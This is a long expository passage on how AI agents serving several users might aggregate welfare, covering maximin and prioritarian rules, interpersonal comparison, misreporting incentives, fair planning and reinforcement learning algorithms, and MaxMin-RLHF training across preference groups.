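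The exponential rule also works below zero, so it suits an agent that can do real damage, but somebody has to define how large a unit is. At $k$ = 0.01, a gain counts half as much for a user who is 69 points better off, and a designer can't judge whether that is reasonable without knowing what 69 points amount to in a colleague's working life. For an agent with a narrow job, it may be simpler to keep the power family and set the zero so low that nothing the agent does can push a user below it, though the position of the zero would still affect the agent's choices.

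### Stretching each user's scores

A designer who can't compare the users directly may try to calculate a comparison. A common method scores each user's best available option 1 and the worst 0, and places the others proportionally in between.

| | A | B | C | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Option 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.88 |
| Option 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

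Maximin now picks option 2 instead of option 3. Under option 2, A was the worst-off user on the original scale but is the best off on the stretched one. The stretched scores measure how close each user comes to their own best available outcome, and option 2 brings A close to it, even though none of the options is very good for A.

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, explains that rules of this kind escape Arrow's theorem by dropping the condition that the ranking of two options should depend on those two alone. Suppose the assistant could also do nothing all month, which would leave every user at 0. This becomes each user's worst option, and the stretched sums become 2.31 for option 1 and 2.44 for option 2. A utilitarian assistant therefore switches to option 2 because of an added option that nobody would choose. Baccelli adds that stretching doesn't really avoid comparisons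 between people, since it compares how large one difference is relative to another in each person's scores. It also makes the moral assumption that A's best outcome matters as much as C's.

### When users report their own welfare

If the assistant relies on what users tell it, maximin rewards anyone who claims to be worse off than they are. Suppose C reports a tenth of the true figures, or 8, 6 and 3.6 for the three options. C now appears to be the worst off under every option, so maximin picks option 1, where C's reported figure is highest. This actually gives C 80 instead of 36, while A, whom the rule should protect, falls from 32 to 10.

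The same lie would hurt C under the utilitarian rule, which would switch to option 2 and leave C with 60 instead of 80. Under that rule, users benefit from exaggerating how much they stand to gain. If A multiplied every figure by ten, the assistant would pick option 2 and A would get 30 instead of 10. Under the power family, C's lie fails at γ = 2 but succeeds at γ = 3, so raising γ to protect the worst off also gives users more reason to pretend to be among them.

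This kind of rescaling does not change which option the logarithmic rule selects, provided, as Baccelli notes, that every number is positive. Shifting the zero point of one user's scale can change the selection. Adding 20 to all of A's numbers switches it from option 2 to option 1. B could cause the same switch by subtracting 33.5 from all of B's own numbers, and would gain 15 points from it.

Neither trick works on stretched scores, because C's false reports stretch to the same 1, 0.55 and 0 as the true ones. But C can still misreport how option 2 compares with the others. If doing nothing is among the options, C only has to report 48 instead of 60 for option 2 to make the utilitarian assistant choose option 1 again.

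### What preference data leave out

Watching what people choose might seem safer than asking them how they are. Developers who train reward models often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward and assumes that larger differences in reward produce more consistent choices. If $r_i(x)$ is the reward of answer $x$ for user $i$, the probability that the user prefers $x$ to $y$ is

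$$P_i(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i(x)-r_i(y))}}$$

Only the difference between the two rewards appears in the formula. If somebody adds a constant $c_i$ to all of user $i$'s rewards, it cancels:

$$(r_i(x)+c_i)-(r_i(y)+c_i) = r_i(x)-r_i(y)$$

Every predicted choice therefore stays the same. Suppose each user's reward for an option is a tenth of the welfare number, so that A's rewards are 1, 3 and 3.2. The model predicts that A will choose option 2 over option 1 about 88% of the time. If we add 10 to each of A's rewards, the model still predicts 88%, but maximin switches from option 3 to option 1. No amount of data on A's choices would show which set of rewards was right, so we can't use that data to determine who is worst off.

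A developer can fix the constant by convention, for example by setting each user's average reward to zero. Maximin then picks option 2. But the convention assumes that all users are equally well off on average, when the developer needed to find out whether they are.

Comparisons of welfare differences between users are also unreliable, because the fitted scale mixes how much a user cares with how consistently the user chooses. Suppose the fitted reward is welfare multiplied by a consistency factor $\beta_i$. If A cares twice as much as B about some difference but chooses half as consistently, perhaps because A answers in a hurry, the two products are equal. If both products are 1, both users choose the better answer 73% of the time, and the model treats their stakes as equal. Preference data alone therefore leave the zero and the unit of every user's welfare scale unknown, which is the situation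 Sen analysed.

### Measures that could supply levels

People do compare lives, and Adler and Decancq offer a principle to support these comparisons: two people with the same circumstances and the same preferences are equally well off. The principle also applies to gains. If Thom moves from one situation to another, and Stacey has made the same move with the same preferences, he gains as much as she did. Comparison is difficult when people differ in both circumstances and preferences, and each of the main measures handles this case differently.

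Rawls compared people by all-purpose goods, which he called primary goods. An assistant's nearest equivalent is the hours it spends on each user. Measuring resources avoids the problem of expensive tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether it is fair to count a modest person with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, and a measure of resources never requires counting them that way. But such a measure ignores what people can do with their share. A's requests are hard, so the assistant might spend more hours on A than on anyone else and finish nothing for A, yet A would still rank as the best-off colleague.

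Reported satisfaction reflects A's disappointment, but people use rating scales differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about voters who grade candidates, since an A from a lenient grader may mean less than a B from a tough one. Expensive tastes are also a problem here. If C is content only with beautifully formatted reports, C's ratings stay low and maximin keeps sending help to C. Adaptation to hardship has the opposite effect on A, who may have come last for so long that they now rate a late, half-finished report eight out of ten. Both distortions shift help from undemanding users to demanding ones, even when everyone reports honestly.

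Equivalent income is meant to reflect people's preferences without relying on their moods. For someone in poor health, it is the income that, combined with perfect health, they would find as good as their actual income and health. A designer could apply the same method to hours and delays. Suppose A and B both wait three days, and the assistant spends ten hours on A's work and seven on B's. A would give up two of those hours to avoid each day of delay, and B would give up half an hour. A's situation is then as good as four hours of prompt help and B's is as good as five and a half, so A is worse off.

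The answer depends on the reference point. If the reference were a three-day delay instead of none, the figures would be ten and seven, and B would be worse off. Adler and Decancq treat the choice of reference as an ethical one, and the argument they describe for using perfect health as the reference carries over quite well to delays. When nobody is ill, people can compare incomes without knowing what each would pay for better health. Similarly, when nobody waits, colleagues can compare hours without knowing how many each would give up for a shorter wait. The measure still leaves out how strongly users feel. It measures both colleagues in hours without delay, but adding up their gains requires assuming that one more such hour is worth as much to A as to B.

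A lottery-based measure uses gambles to find how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Voorhoeve, in *Matthew D. Adler*, describes a scale that health economists use, on which death at a young age is 0 and a healthy life of 90 years is 1. The value of 90 years in poorer health is the probability $p$ at which a person is indifferent between that life and a gamble with a chance $p$ of 90 healthy years and early death otherwise. A team assistant could use 0 for an untouched request and 1 for one that it completes on time. If user A finds a half-finished report as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of a finished report and an untouched one otherwise, the half-finished report scores 0.4.

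The fixed endpoints improve on stretched scores because adding or removing options doesn't move them. But like slowdown, they give a hobby project as much weight as a hospital rota. A user's caution also distorts the scores. A cautious user needs a higher chance of success before giving up a sure thing, so the same half-finished report might score 0.6 for that user and 0.4 for a bolder one. Maximin would then favour the bolder user, who may be no worse off.

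The measure called extended preferences comes from Harsanyi's idea that comparing two people means comparing two lives. In Voorhoeve's example, Zelda considers whether it is better to be Arthur, an Epicurean philosopher, or Bob, a Lutheran preacher, each with his own beliefs and desires. Matthew Adler, whose book Voorhoeve is reviewing, objects that she can't answer from self-interest, since nobody with Arthur's body, memories and desires would be Zelda. Adler would have her rank the two lives directly. Voorhoeve suggests that she could instead imagine losing her memory and wondering which of the two she will be, but he concedes that this may not help if memories and values are part of who she is.

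For an agent, a bigger difficulty is that the judges will disagree. A strict Lutheran may not rank lives by pleasure, as an Epicurean does. A panel of colleagues asked whose week they would least like to have would probably agree more often, because they would be comparing workloads and deadlines rather than philosophies of life. But they would need to know a lot about one another.

Privacy limits all of these measures to some degree. The assistant already has its record of hours, but it can learn that A is behind because of an illness only if A says so, and in a shared channel the others may read it too. Even if A tells only the assistant, its decisions can reveal that something is wrong. If everyone knows that the assistant puts the worst-off user first, B and C can guess that A is in trouble when A suddenly gets priority. A might reasonably prefer worse service to being exposed in this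 way. An operator can let users keep such things private and have the assistant treat them as average, but the users with the most to hide may well be the ones who should get priority.

### Whether prioritarianism is utilitarianism on another scale

The choice of measure also bears on whether prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism. Suppose a designer takes the square root of every welfare number, treats the results as the true welfare numbers, and adds them up. The sum is utilitarian on the new scale and prioritarian on the old one, and option 2 ranks first either way. The philosopher John Broome has questioned on these grounds whether the two views differ.

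According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prioritarians reply that the two scales imply different facts about welfare. In the move from option 1 to option 2, A gains 20 points and C loses 20 on the old scale, but on the new scale A gains 2.31 and C loses only 1.20. A designer must not choose a scale because its result looks fairest. The scale has to be a plausible measure of welfare regardless of what it implies the assistant should do.

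This reply is good when something other than the moral ranking fixes the size of people's gains. People's answers about gambles might do so, if one accepts that they measure welfare and not just caution. Comparisons of welfare levels can't, because they fit both scales equally well. Hours can't either, because adding up their square roots could mean giving priority to the worse off or just allowing for the smaller benefit of extra hours. A and C have no reason to care which it means, since the assistant treats them the same either way. But it matters if a designer later replaces hours with a better measure of welfare. If the new measure already allows for the smaller benefit of extra hours and the designer keeps the square roots, the assistant will favour the worse off more strongly than before.

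### Acting on incomplete comparisons

An agent's ranking of everybody's welfare can be incomplete as long as it lets the agent choose between its options. Adler counts one life as better than another only when everyone's informed extended preferences agree, and otherwise treats the two as incomparable. Voorhoeve fears that people's ideas of a good life differ so much that governments using this rule couldn't rank most policies. He prefers a public standard such as the health scale, which an authority can use without endorsing it as the truth about the good life.

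Partial comparability is more promising for a small agent. Suppose a designer trusts the example's numbers except that each user's scale may be up to 20% too high or too low. Under maximin, the designer can still rule out option 1, because A has at most 12 there and nobody can be below 24 under the other two options. The designer can't choose between options 2 and 3, however. Option 3 is better for the worst off if the numbers are exactly right, but if A's true levels are 20% higher and B's are 20% lower, option 2 is better, with a minimum of 36 compared with about 27 under option 3.

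The same errors affect the other rules less. In a move from option 1 to option 2, A gains at most 24 and the others together lose at least 28, so the utilitarian rule still favors option 1. The logarithmic rule still picks option 2, because multiplying each person's score by a different factor doesn't change its ordering of the options. Maximin requires only a ranking of who is worse off than whom, but under option 3 the three colleagues are so close that even this is hard to establish. A maximin agent is likely to face this problem often, because it keeps choosing options that bring people close together. When the assistant can't rank the users, it could choose the remaining option with the larger total, here option 2, or ask somebody.

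### Asking users

Questions cost users time, so an agent has to decide when they are worth it. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model an AI tool that receives a vague request and has to fill in the details. Each user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, although individuals depart from their group's pattern here and there. The tool asks about $k$ of the preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets $B$ of them wrong, the user's welfare number is

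$$n - k - B$$

A tool that maximises average welfare may ask no questions when one group is small, because questions would burden the majority more than they would help the minority. It guesses what the majority would want, so users with minority tastes regularly get the wrong thing. As γ, the degree of priority given to the worse off, rises from zero, the best number of questions can rise at first but later falls back to zero. In this model, each question lowers a user's welfare by as much as a correct guess raises it. However many questions the tool asks, a user whose remaining preferences are all unexpected therefore ends up with no net welfare. At very high γ, only that user's welfare counts, so asking questions doesn't help.

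The result depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. Park and colleagues also used real data, in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi, and set the penalty for each question at 0.3 of a correct guess. The best number of questions was then 4 at γ = 0, 9 at γ = 5 and all 10 at γ = 10. Asking all 10 leaves every user with 7 points out of 10, which is a good minimum, whereas asking every question in the theoretical model leaves everyone with zero. A designer who wants to protect people with unusual needs should therefore try to make questions quick to answer before deciding how many to ask.

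These questions reveal what a user wants, which is easier to find out than whether one user is worse off than another. The model also assumes that users answer honestly and that answering is equally burdensome for everyone, though Park and colleagues acknowledge that the burden varies in reality. For example, the worst-off user may be an overloaded colleague who has the least time to explain why they are badly off.

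Still, a shared assistant can use the same reasoning to decide which questions to skip. Under maximin, it doesn't need to ask whether C has 50 or 80 under option 1, because A's 10 is the lowest number either way. Under the square-root rule, one extra point for A under option 1 would change the decision, so asking A is worth the interruption. It is better to ask who is waiting for the work and what will happen if it isn't ready by Friday than to ask how urgent it is on a scale of one to ten, because colleagues can check the answer and exaggeration is riskier. Where nobody can check, an operator could limit each user to a few "urgent" requests a month. That would stop C from marking everything urgent, but A would run out in a month when everything really was urgent.

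## Planning and learning algorithms tested in simulation

A designer who trusts the welfare numbers and has chosen a rule still has to find the policy that ranks highest under that rule. With three options, the designer can compare them in a table. But an agent that takes hundreds of actions in changing circumstances has too many possible policies to list, so computer scientists have written algorithms that search for the best one. They usually test these algorithms in simulated worlds.

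### A linear programme for the worst-off user

A planner is an algorithm that starts with a model of its simulated world. The model specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward each user receives along the way.

Maximin is awkward for a planner because the lowest return, unlike a total, doesn't build up step by step. Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, get round this by searching over frequencies. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions counting for less, and let $r_i(s,a)$ be user $i$'s reward each time. The planner solves:

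$$\max_{x,z}\ z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) \ge z \ \text{ for every user } i$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = b(s') + \lambda \sum_{s,a} T(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \ \text{ for every state } s', \qquad x(s,a)\ge 0$$

The first condition lets no user expect less than $z$, so maximising $z$ does the best for the worst-off user. The second keeps the frequencies consistent with $b(s')$, the probability of starting in state $s'$, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The discount factor $\lambda$ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The objective and both conditions use only weighted sums, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. The frequencies then give the policy. If the agent takes one of two actions in a state three times as often as the other, it should choose them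 with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4.

The best policy may have to randomise. In the earlier weekly choice between (10, 0), (0, 10) and (3, 3) for A and B, the programme picks each of the first two options half the time and reaches $z$ = 5. But 5 is an expectation, and if there is only one week, either A or B gets nothing. For designers who care about the lowest return that actually occurs, Zhang and Shah (2015), in *On Fairness in Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, use the same programme to bound the best achievable expected value of that return. The upper bound is $z$, and the lower bound is the average that the programme's own policy achieves in repeated simulations. When the bounds are close, the designer knows that the policy is nearly optimal. For a single week they are 5 and 0, which is little help, since the best achievable value is 3, from choosing (3, 3).

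To get leximin, the planner solves further programmes. Suppose the options give users A, B and C returns of (4, 10, 0), (4, 0, 10) or (4, 3, 3). No policy can raise A above 4, so $z$ = 4, but many policies achieve that, including one that leaves everyone at exactly 4. The planner therefore checks which users at the minimum could gain without anyone else falling below it. A couldn't, so the planner fixes A at 4 and maximises the lowest return among the others, which gives B and C 5 each. It continues until it has fixed every user. *Long-term Fairness with Bounded Worst-case Losses* (Balan, Richards and Luke, 2008) uses a procedure for repeated choices in which the number of linear programmes grows at most with the square of the number of actions.

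### The same problem as a game

Another way to find the maximin policy is to imagine a game against an opponent. The planner chooses a policy, or a random mixture of policies. The opponent divides one unit of weight among the users, and the planner scores the weighted sum of their returns. Because the opponent tries to keep this score low, it shifts weight towards whoever is doing worst. If $V_i(\pi)$ is user $i$'s expected return under policy $\pi$ and $q_i$ is that user's weight, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives

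$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i(\pi) = \min_q \max_\pi \sum_i q_i V_i(\pi)$$

The right-hand side helps because, for any fixed weights, it leaves an ordinary planning problem with a single reward. The algorithm in Zhang and Shah's 2014 paper starts by solving a very small game. It then searches for a policy that does better against the current weights and for a user who fares worse under the current mixture of policies. It adds whatever it finds to the game and repeats until it finds nothing new.

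For A and B, the first policy might always favour A. B then gets 0, so the opponent puts all the weight on B. The planner adds the best reply, which always favours B. With both policies available, the planner mixes them equally, the opponent weights the users equally, and neither can improve on 5. The planner has to keep the mixture because it can't be recovered from the final weights alone, since a policy that always favours A also scores 5 when the weights are equal.

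### What maximin cost in a simulated factory

Zhang and Shah add a very small multiple of the users' average return to the minimum, so that total welfare breaks ties. This prevents the waste that plain maximin allows, but it isn't quite leximin. In the three-user example, it ranks (4, 4, 6) and (4, 5, 5) equally.

They tested the rule on a simulated production line with four work cells, which stand in for users, and 20 units of a shared resource. Neighbouring cells can pass each other one unit at a time. A cell's reward is the number of part-finished products it can process. They compared their policy with the utilitarian one and with no sharing. The sums below are calculated from their figures.

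| | No sharing | Utilitarian | Maximin with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 180.41 | 117.44 | 250.59 |
| Cell 2 | 198.45 | 184.20 | 250.59 |
| Cell 3 | 216.49 | 290.69 | 250.59 |
| Cell 4 | 234.53 | 444.08 | 250.59 |
| Sum | 829.88 | 1,036.41 | 1,002.36 |

Maximin more than doubled the lowest return and reduced the total by only 3.3%. Under maximin, every cell also did better than it would have without sharing, whereas the utilitarian policy left two cells worse off.

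This is a very favourable case for maximin. The slowest cell largely determines the output of the whole line, so a factory owner with no interest in fairness would want the same policy. In the team assistant example, choosing option 3 over option 1 reduces the total by 32%. The size of the loss depends on how efficiently an agent can shift benefits from one user to another, so a result from one task is a poor guide to another.

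### When nobody knows how long the work will last

Balan and colleagues ask what to do when the work may stop at any time, whereas the factory planner assumes that it goes on indefinitely. In their example, two professors share an easy class and a hard one each term. Whoever teaches the easy class gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they teach both classes together, each gets 1. They can average 5 each in the long run by alternating.

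Balan and colleagues measure how far each professor has fallen behind this average. If the two alternate, the one who starts with the hard class is 5 behind after every odd term and level after every even one. If each takes two easy terms in a row, one of them is at times 10 behind. If the first professor's order is easy, hard, hard, easy, the shortfall never exceeds 5, and the two take turns being behind. That seems fairer than having the same person fall behind each time, but leximin applied to each person's worst shortfall prefers plain alternation because one professor is then never behind.

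The natural baseline is to choose the action that leaves people least far behind after the next term. Here it makes the professors teach together forever, and each falls another 4 behind every term. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Balan and colleagues instead propose choosing the action used least so far relative to its ideal share. They prove that this method and a close variant keep every shortfall below a fixed limit, however long the work lasts. In a second example, with three people each entitled to an average of 240 per round, the variant never leaves anyone more than 64 behind, while the baseline passes that level in the fourth round.

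These are proofs and worked examples, without simulations. A team assistant could still use the method quite easily, because it only has to count how often it has taken each action.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning goes wrong

An agent that doesn't know how its world works has to learn by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimates of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. After each step, the agent moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it just received plus its highest estimate for the next state. This works when the goal is to maximise the sum of rewards, because past rewards can't change which future is best.

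Under a concave rule, the best next action can depend on what each user has already received. In the earlier example, where a random user gets the first point, it depends on which user that was. The state of the world may look the same whoever got the point, and an ordinary Q-table has only one entry for each action in that state, so it can't store different values for the different histories.

Fan and colleagues change the method in two ways. Each entry in their table is a list, with one estimated future return for every user. The agent also keeps a record $R$ of what each user has received during the episode. After $t$ steps, it usually chooses the action with the highest value of

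$$W\big(R + \lambda^t Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $W$ is the welfare function and $Q(s,a)$ is the list of estimates. It sometimes acts at random so that it keeps exploring. The estimates themselves assume that the agent will ignore its record from the next step onwards, so they can understate what it could achieve.

In one of their tests, a simulated taxi serves customers on several routes and carries one passenger at a time. The welfare score to maximize was a sum of logarithms. They compared their method with the best fixed weights they could find, a rotation between the policies that were best for each route, and their own table used without the record. Their method had the highest welfare score and the second-highest total reward. Fixed weights gave the highest total reward but the lowest welfare score, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. Rotation came close, but only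 after a separate search for the best switching time.

The proof that the table converges is less convincing, because it relies on similar tables always producing similar updates. But when favouring A and favouring B are nearly tied, a tiny change in one estimate can reverse the choice and replace the whole list of returns. The simulations are better evidence that the method works.

Researchers have since adapted these ideas to larger problems. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same linear programme and derives a method for agents that don't know the rules of their environment.

 

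*FairDICE* (2025) trains an agent on a fixed set of past records, which could spare real users the mistakes an agent makes early in learning. In its tests, however, the speed, height and energy use of simulated robots stood in for the competing users.

### Recent measurements of the efficiency cost

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2019) describes an early test that used a generalised Gini rule to train a neural-network controller for the traffic lights at a simulated eight-lane junction. Waiting times became much more even across lanes, and the average wait rose by only 1.5%, from 420.72 to 427.05 time steps.

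Some newer studies report no loss in total reward. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of agents on two games about collecting apples. Each agent also stands in for a user, since it receives its own reward. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. In CleanUp, they grow only if somebody cleans a river. The training method weights each agent's gains by the power family, with γ at 0.5, 1 or 1.5. In Harvest, the groups collected slightly more apples than groups trained on the utilitarian sum, and shared them more equally. In CleanUp, their total was only minimally higher, and an earlier method based on logarithms seemed to do better.

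By definition, no policy has a higher total than the utilitarian optimum. The extra apples therefore show that utilitarian training did not reach that optimum, and that focusing on the agents who were behind helped the group learn. This is a practical benefit, but better utilitarian training might remove it.

Training became unstable when γ was above 1. The weights on successful agents nearly vanished, so learning depended on the weakest agents and suffered when they explored badly or got stuck. A designer who used a γ of around 11, taken from the English health survey, would probably find it very hard to train an agent this way.

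*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) reports a larger improvement. When robots drove 90% of the vehicles, the longest wait was 139.5 seconds, 72% shorter than with ordinary signals, with no loss of overall efficiency. But the system also changed how vehicles crossed junctions and which routes they took, so the comparison with ordinary signals doesn't isolate the effect of fairness. The longest wait was also 63% shorter than under an earlier learned controller, which is a closer comparison.

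*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. Its method penalises unfair differences between two groups of agents. As outcomes became fairer, the agents lost more reward, and the disadvantaged group lost about as much as the other. Maximin and prioritarian rules would both reject such a change, because it leaves the worse-off group with less.

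### Users who value the future differently

Most of these algorithms use one discount factor for everybody. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, let each user have their own. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In any year they can expand it instead, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises their later earnings to $6 million a year. Alice multiplies each further year's money by 2/3 and Bob by 1/3. Their formula gives these discounted returns, in millions of dollars:

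| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 | 22.0 |
| After 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 | 37.9 |
| After 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 | 41.8 |
| After 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 | 42.3 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 | 40.5 |

The utilitarian agent waits two years before expanding the hotel. It has to count the years because the hotel looks the same each year. An agent without memory could instead expand with probability one in four each year. That yields 13.67, more than expanding at once or never but less than waiting two years.

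Bahmani and colleagues consider only the sum. Maximising the product, which ranks plans the same way as the sum of logarithms, would mean waiting three years. Maximin would mean never expanding, because Bob's return is always the lowest. But Alice and Bob receive the same money, and Bob ranks as worse off only because he cares less about later years. A maximin agent that used discounted returns to measure welfare would therefore put impatient users first for no good reason.

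After some point, the best utilitarian policy can follow the most patient user's preferences and consult the others only to break ties, because Bob's stake in distant years shrinks faster than Alice's. The agent works backwards from that point to find the best earlier actions. This computation takes a manageable amount of time unless two users' discount factors are extremely close, whereas finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard. In tests with 30 states, the method handled up to 101 users. These results don't carry over to concave rules, for which past benefits matter as well as the year.

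### More users and separate agents

Adding a user to the linear programme adds only one condition if that user brings no new states, but users usually bring some. If each of ten colleagues has a project that can be in five states, there are nearly ten million combinations. On Zhang and Shah's production line, the linear programme took 22 minutes for four cells and 20 units of resource, and about 90 minutes for five cells and ten units. The game method took 35 and 49 seconds on the same two problems, partly because it used approximations, which reduced the lowest return by less than 8%. With six cells and 18 units, the game method took 43 minutes.

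The computers were ordinary for their time, but the number of combinations would still multiply on faster ones. Fan and colleagues' method also learned more slowly as they added users. Balan and colleagues point out, however, that their algorithms count users who get identical rewards from every action as one user. An operator with thousands of users might therefore plan for a few dozen types, at the risk of overlooking somebody who fits none of them.

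Dividing the work among separate agents makes planning easier but can reduce what users get from a fair policy. Suppose two agents each control half of what A and B need. If the agents share a coin toss, both help A or both help B, and each user can expect 5. If each agent tosses its own coin, they help different people half the time, and each user then gets only 3, which lowers the expected amount to 4. Zhang and Shah prove that separate agents do as well as the central policy when that policy doesn't randomise.

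Training agents separately can also make their profits lower and less equal. In the simulations in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026), agents that learned independently earned an average profit of 0.62 and scored 0.78 on Jain's index, which is 1 when everyone earns the same. Agents trained centrally with a related method earned 0.79 and scored 0.96. The choice of algorithm mattered too, since agents trained with another method, MASAC, made no profit.

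Separate agents may cooperate more readily if each gives some weight to the others' welfare. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) calculate how much weight is enough in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. When each agent maximises its own payoff plus a multiple of the other's, cooperation is stable only if that multiple is at least 1. If the agents use logarithms of the payoffs instead, about 0.47 is enough, because the exploited agent's fall from 3 to 1 counts for more. At 0.47, however, mutual refusal to cooperate is also stable, so agents that start by refusing may never reach the better outcome.

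### Welfare numbers that the designer supplies

All of these algorithms take the rewards as given, so a better algorithm would not correct an error in them. Suppose the designer believes that A and B each gain 10 from a week of full attention, but A really gains 20. The maximin planner divides the weeks equally and calculates that each user averages 5. In fact, A averages 10 and B averages 5. The correct maximin policy would give B two-thirds of the weeks, and both would average about 6.7.

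The logarithmic rule avoids this error because it divides the weeks equally whichever figure is right. Fan and colleagues saw the same effect in a game about gathering gold, gems and swords. When they raised the value of swords, an agent with fixed weights began to neglect gems, while the logarithmic agent kept roughly the same balance. But no rule can correct for a harm that the designer left out of the rewards.

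The designer also decides what counts as efficiency. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) seeks the best trade-off between fairness to a platform's participants and the platform's own reward. A loss measured that way may fall on the operator, whereas Zhang and Shah's 3.3% is a loss to the cells as a group. The simulated agents also all value an apple equally, and none can exaggerate its hunger or stop using the service after coming last too often.

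## Training language models on the preferences of different groups

In the simulations, the designer supplied every user's rewards. Developers of language models have to infer rewards from people's choices between answers, and they usually fit one reward model to everybody's choices. When groups want different things, how developers combine their choices determines whose wishes the language model follows.

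### What one reward model does with disagreement

Suppose that 80% of the people who compare film reviews like cheerful ones and 20% like short ones. Shown a long cheerful review and a short flat one, members of the large group pick the cheerful one 90% of the time, and members of the small group pick it 20% of the time. Over all the choices, the cheerful review wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of the time. A reward model fitted to anonymous choices can reproduce only that 76%. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that this averaging is general (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the data and $p_u$ is the probability that its members prefer one answer to another, the best-fitting single reward model aims at

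$$p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u$$

The next stage of training can make the imbalance worse, leaving a group that supplied a fifth of the data with almost no influence. The developer trains the language model to increase its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model was equally likely to write either review, the trained model writes the cheerful one 76% of the time at β = 1 and 99.7% at β = 0.2.

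Averaging choices isn't utilitarian either. If 85% of people pick answer A over answer B 60% of the time, and the other 15% pick B 99% of the time, A wins just over 51% of all choices, so the single reward model favours it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each member of the large group gains about 0.41 in reward from A rather than B, and each member of the small group loses about 4.6. Weighted by group size, the loss is twice the gain. If rewards are comparable between the groups, a utilitarian would pick B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training on pooled choices as following an implicit aggregation rule.

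Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how badly the single model fits a group. If $\phi^*$ stands for its parameters and $\phi_u^*$ for the parameters that would fit group $u$, then

$$\lVert \phi^*-\phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $D$ limits the size of the features that describe an answer. The group's distinctiveness, $\epsilon$, is how much further its choice probabilities are from those of a comparison group than any other group's are. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities. A second theorem gives a similar lower bound on the reward the group loses after the developer trains the language model.

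In this formula, a group's distinctiveness matters more than its size. Doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the bound, whereas cutting a group's share from 20% to 1% raises it by less than a quarter. The bound also does not cover some groups that pooled training may serve badly. If two small groups have the same unusual tastes, neither is more distinctive than the other, so the theorem guarantees nothing about either.

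Giving every group equal weight in the pooled data does not always solve the problem. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half the population assigns rewards of 1, ½ and 0 to answers X, Y and Z, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. Every pair of answers ties in the pooled data, so the data don't identify Y as the compromise. A tie-break may select X or Z by chance, which leaves half the people with a reward of 0. If the developer keeps the two groups' rewards separate, maximin and the logarithmic rule both select Y. The utilitarian rule still ranks the three answers equally because their total rewards are the same.

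### Training for the group that is doing worst

*MaxMin-RLHF* learns a separate reward model for each group without knowing in advance who belongs to which. The developer chooses the number of groups. An expectation-maximisation procedure then assigns each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's choices, and refits each model to the choices of the people assigned to it. Better models lead to better assignments, so the procedure repeats both steps until the models and assignments stop changing.

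The language model then trains towards this goal, in which $r_u(x,y)$ is group $u$'s reward for answer $y$ to request $x$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term penalizes drift from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each round, the program calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and makes one update to raise the lowest. When a different group becomes the lowest, the updates switch to that group, much as the opponent in the planning game shifts weight to whoever is doing worst.

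The first experiment trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. Of the simulated people, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced very positive reviews that were longer than the smaller group wanted, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test because the two preferences are compatible.

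The second experiment used the language model Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 simulate each group's members, based on instructions about the group's tastes. The experiment first measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Large group : small group | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
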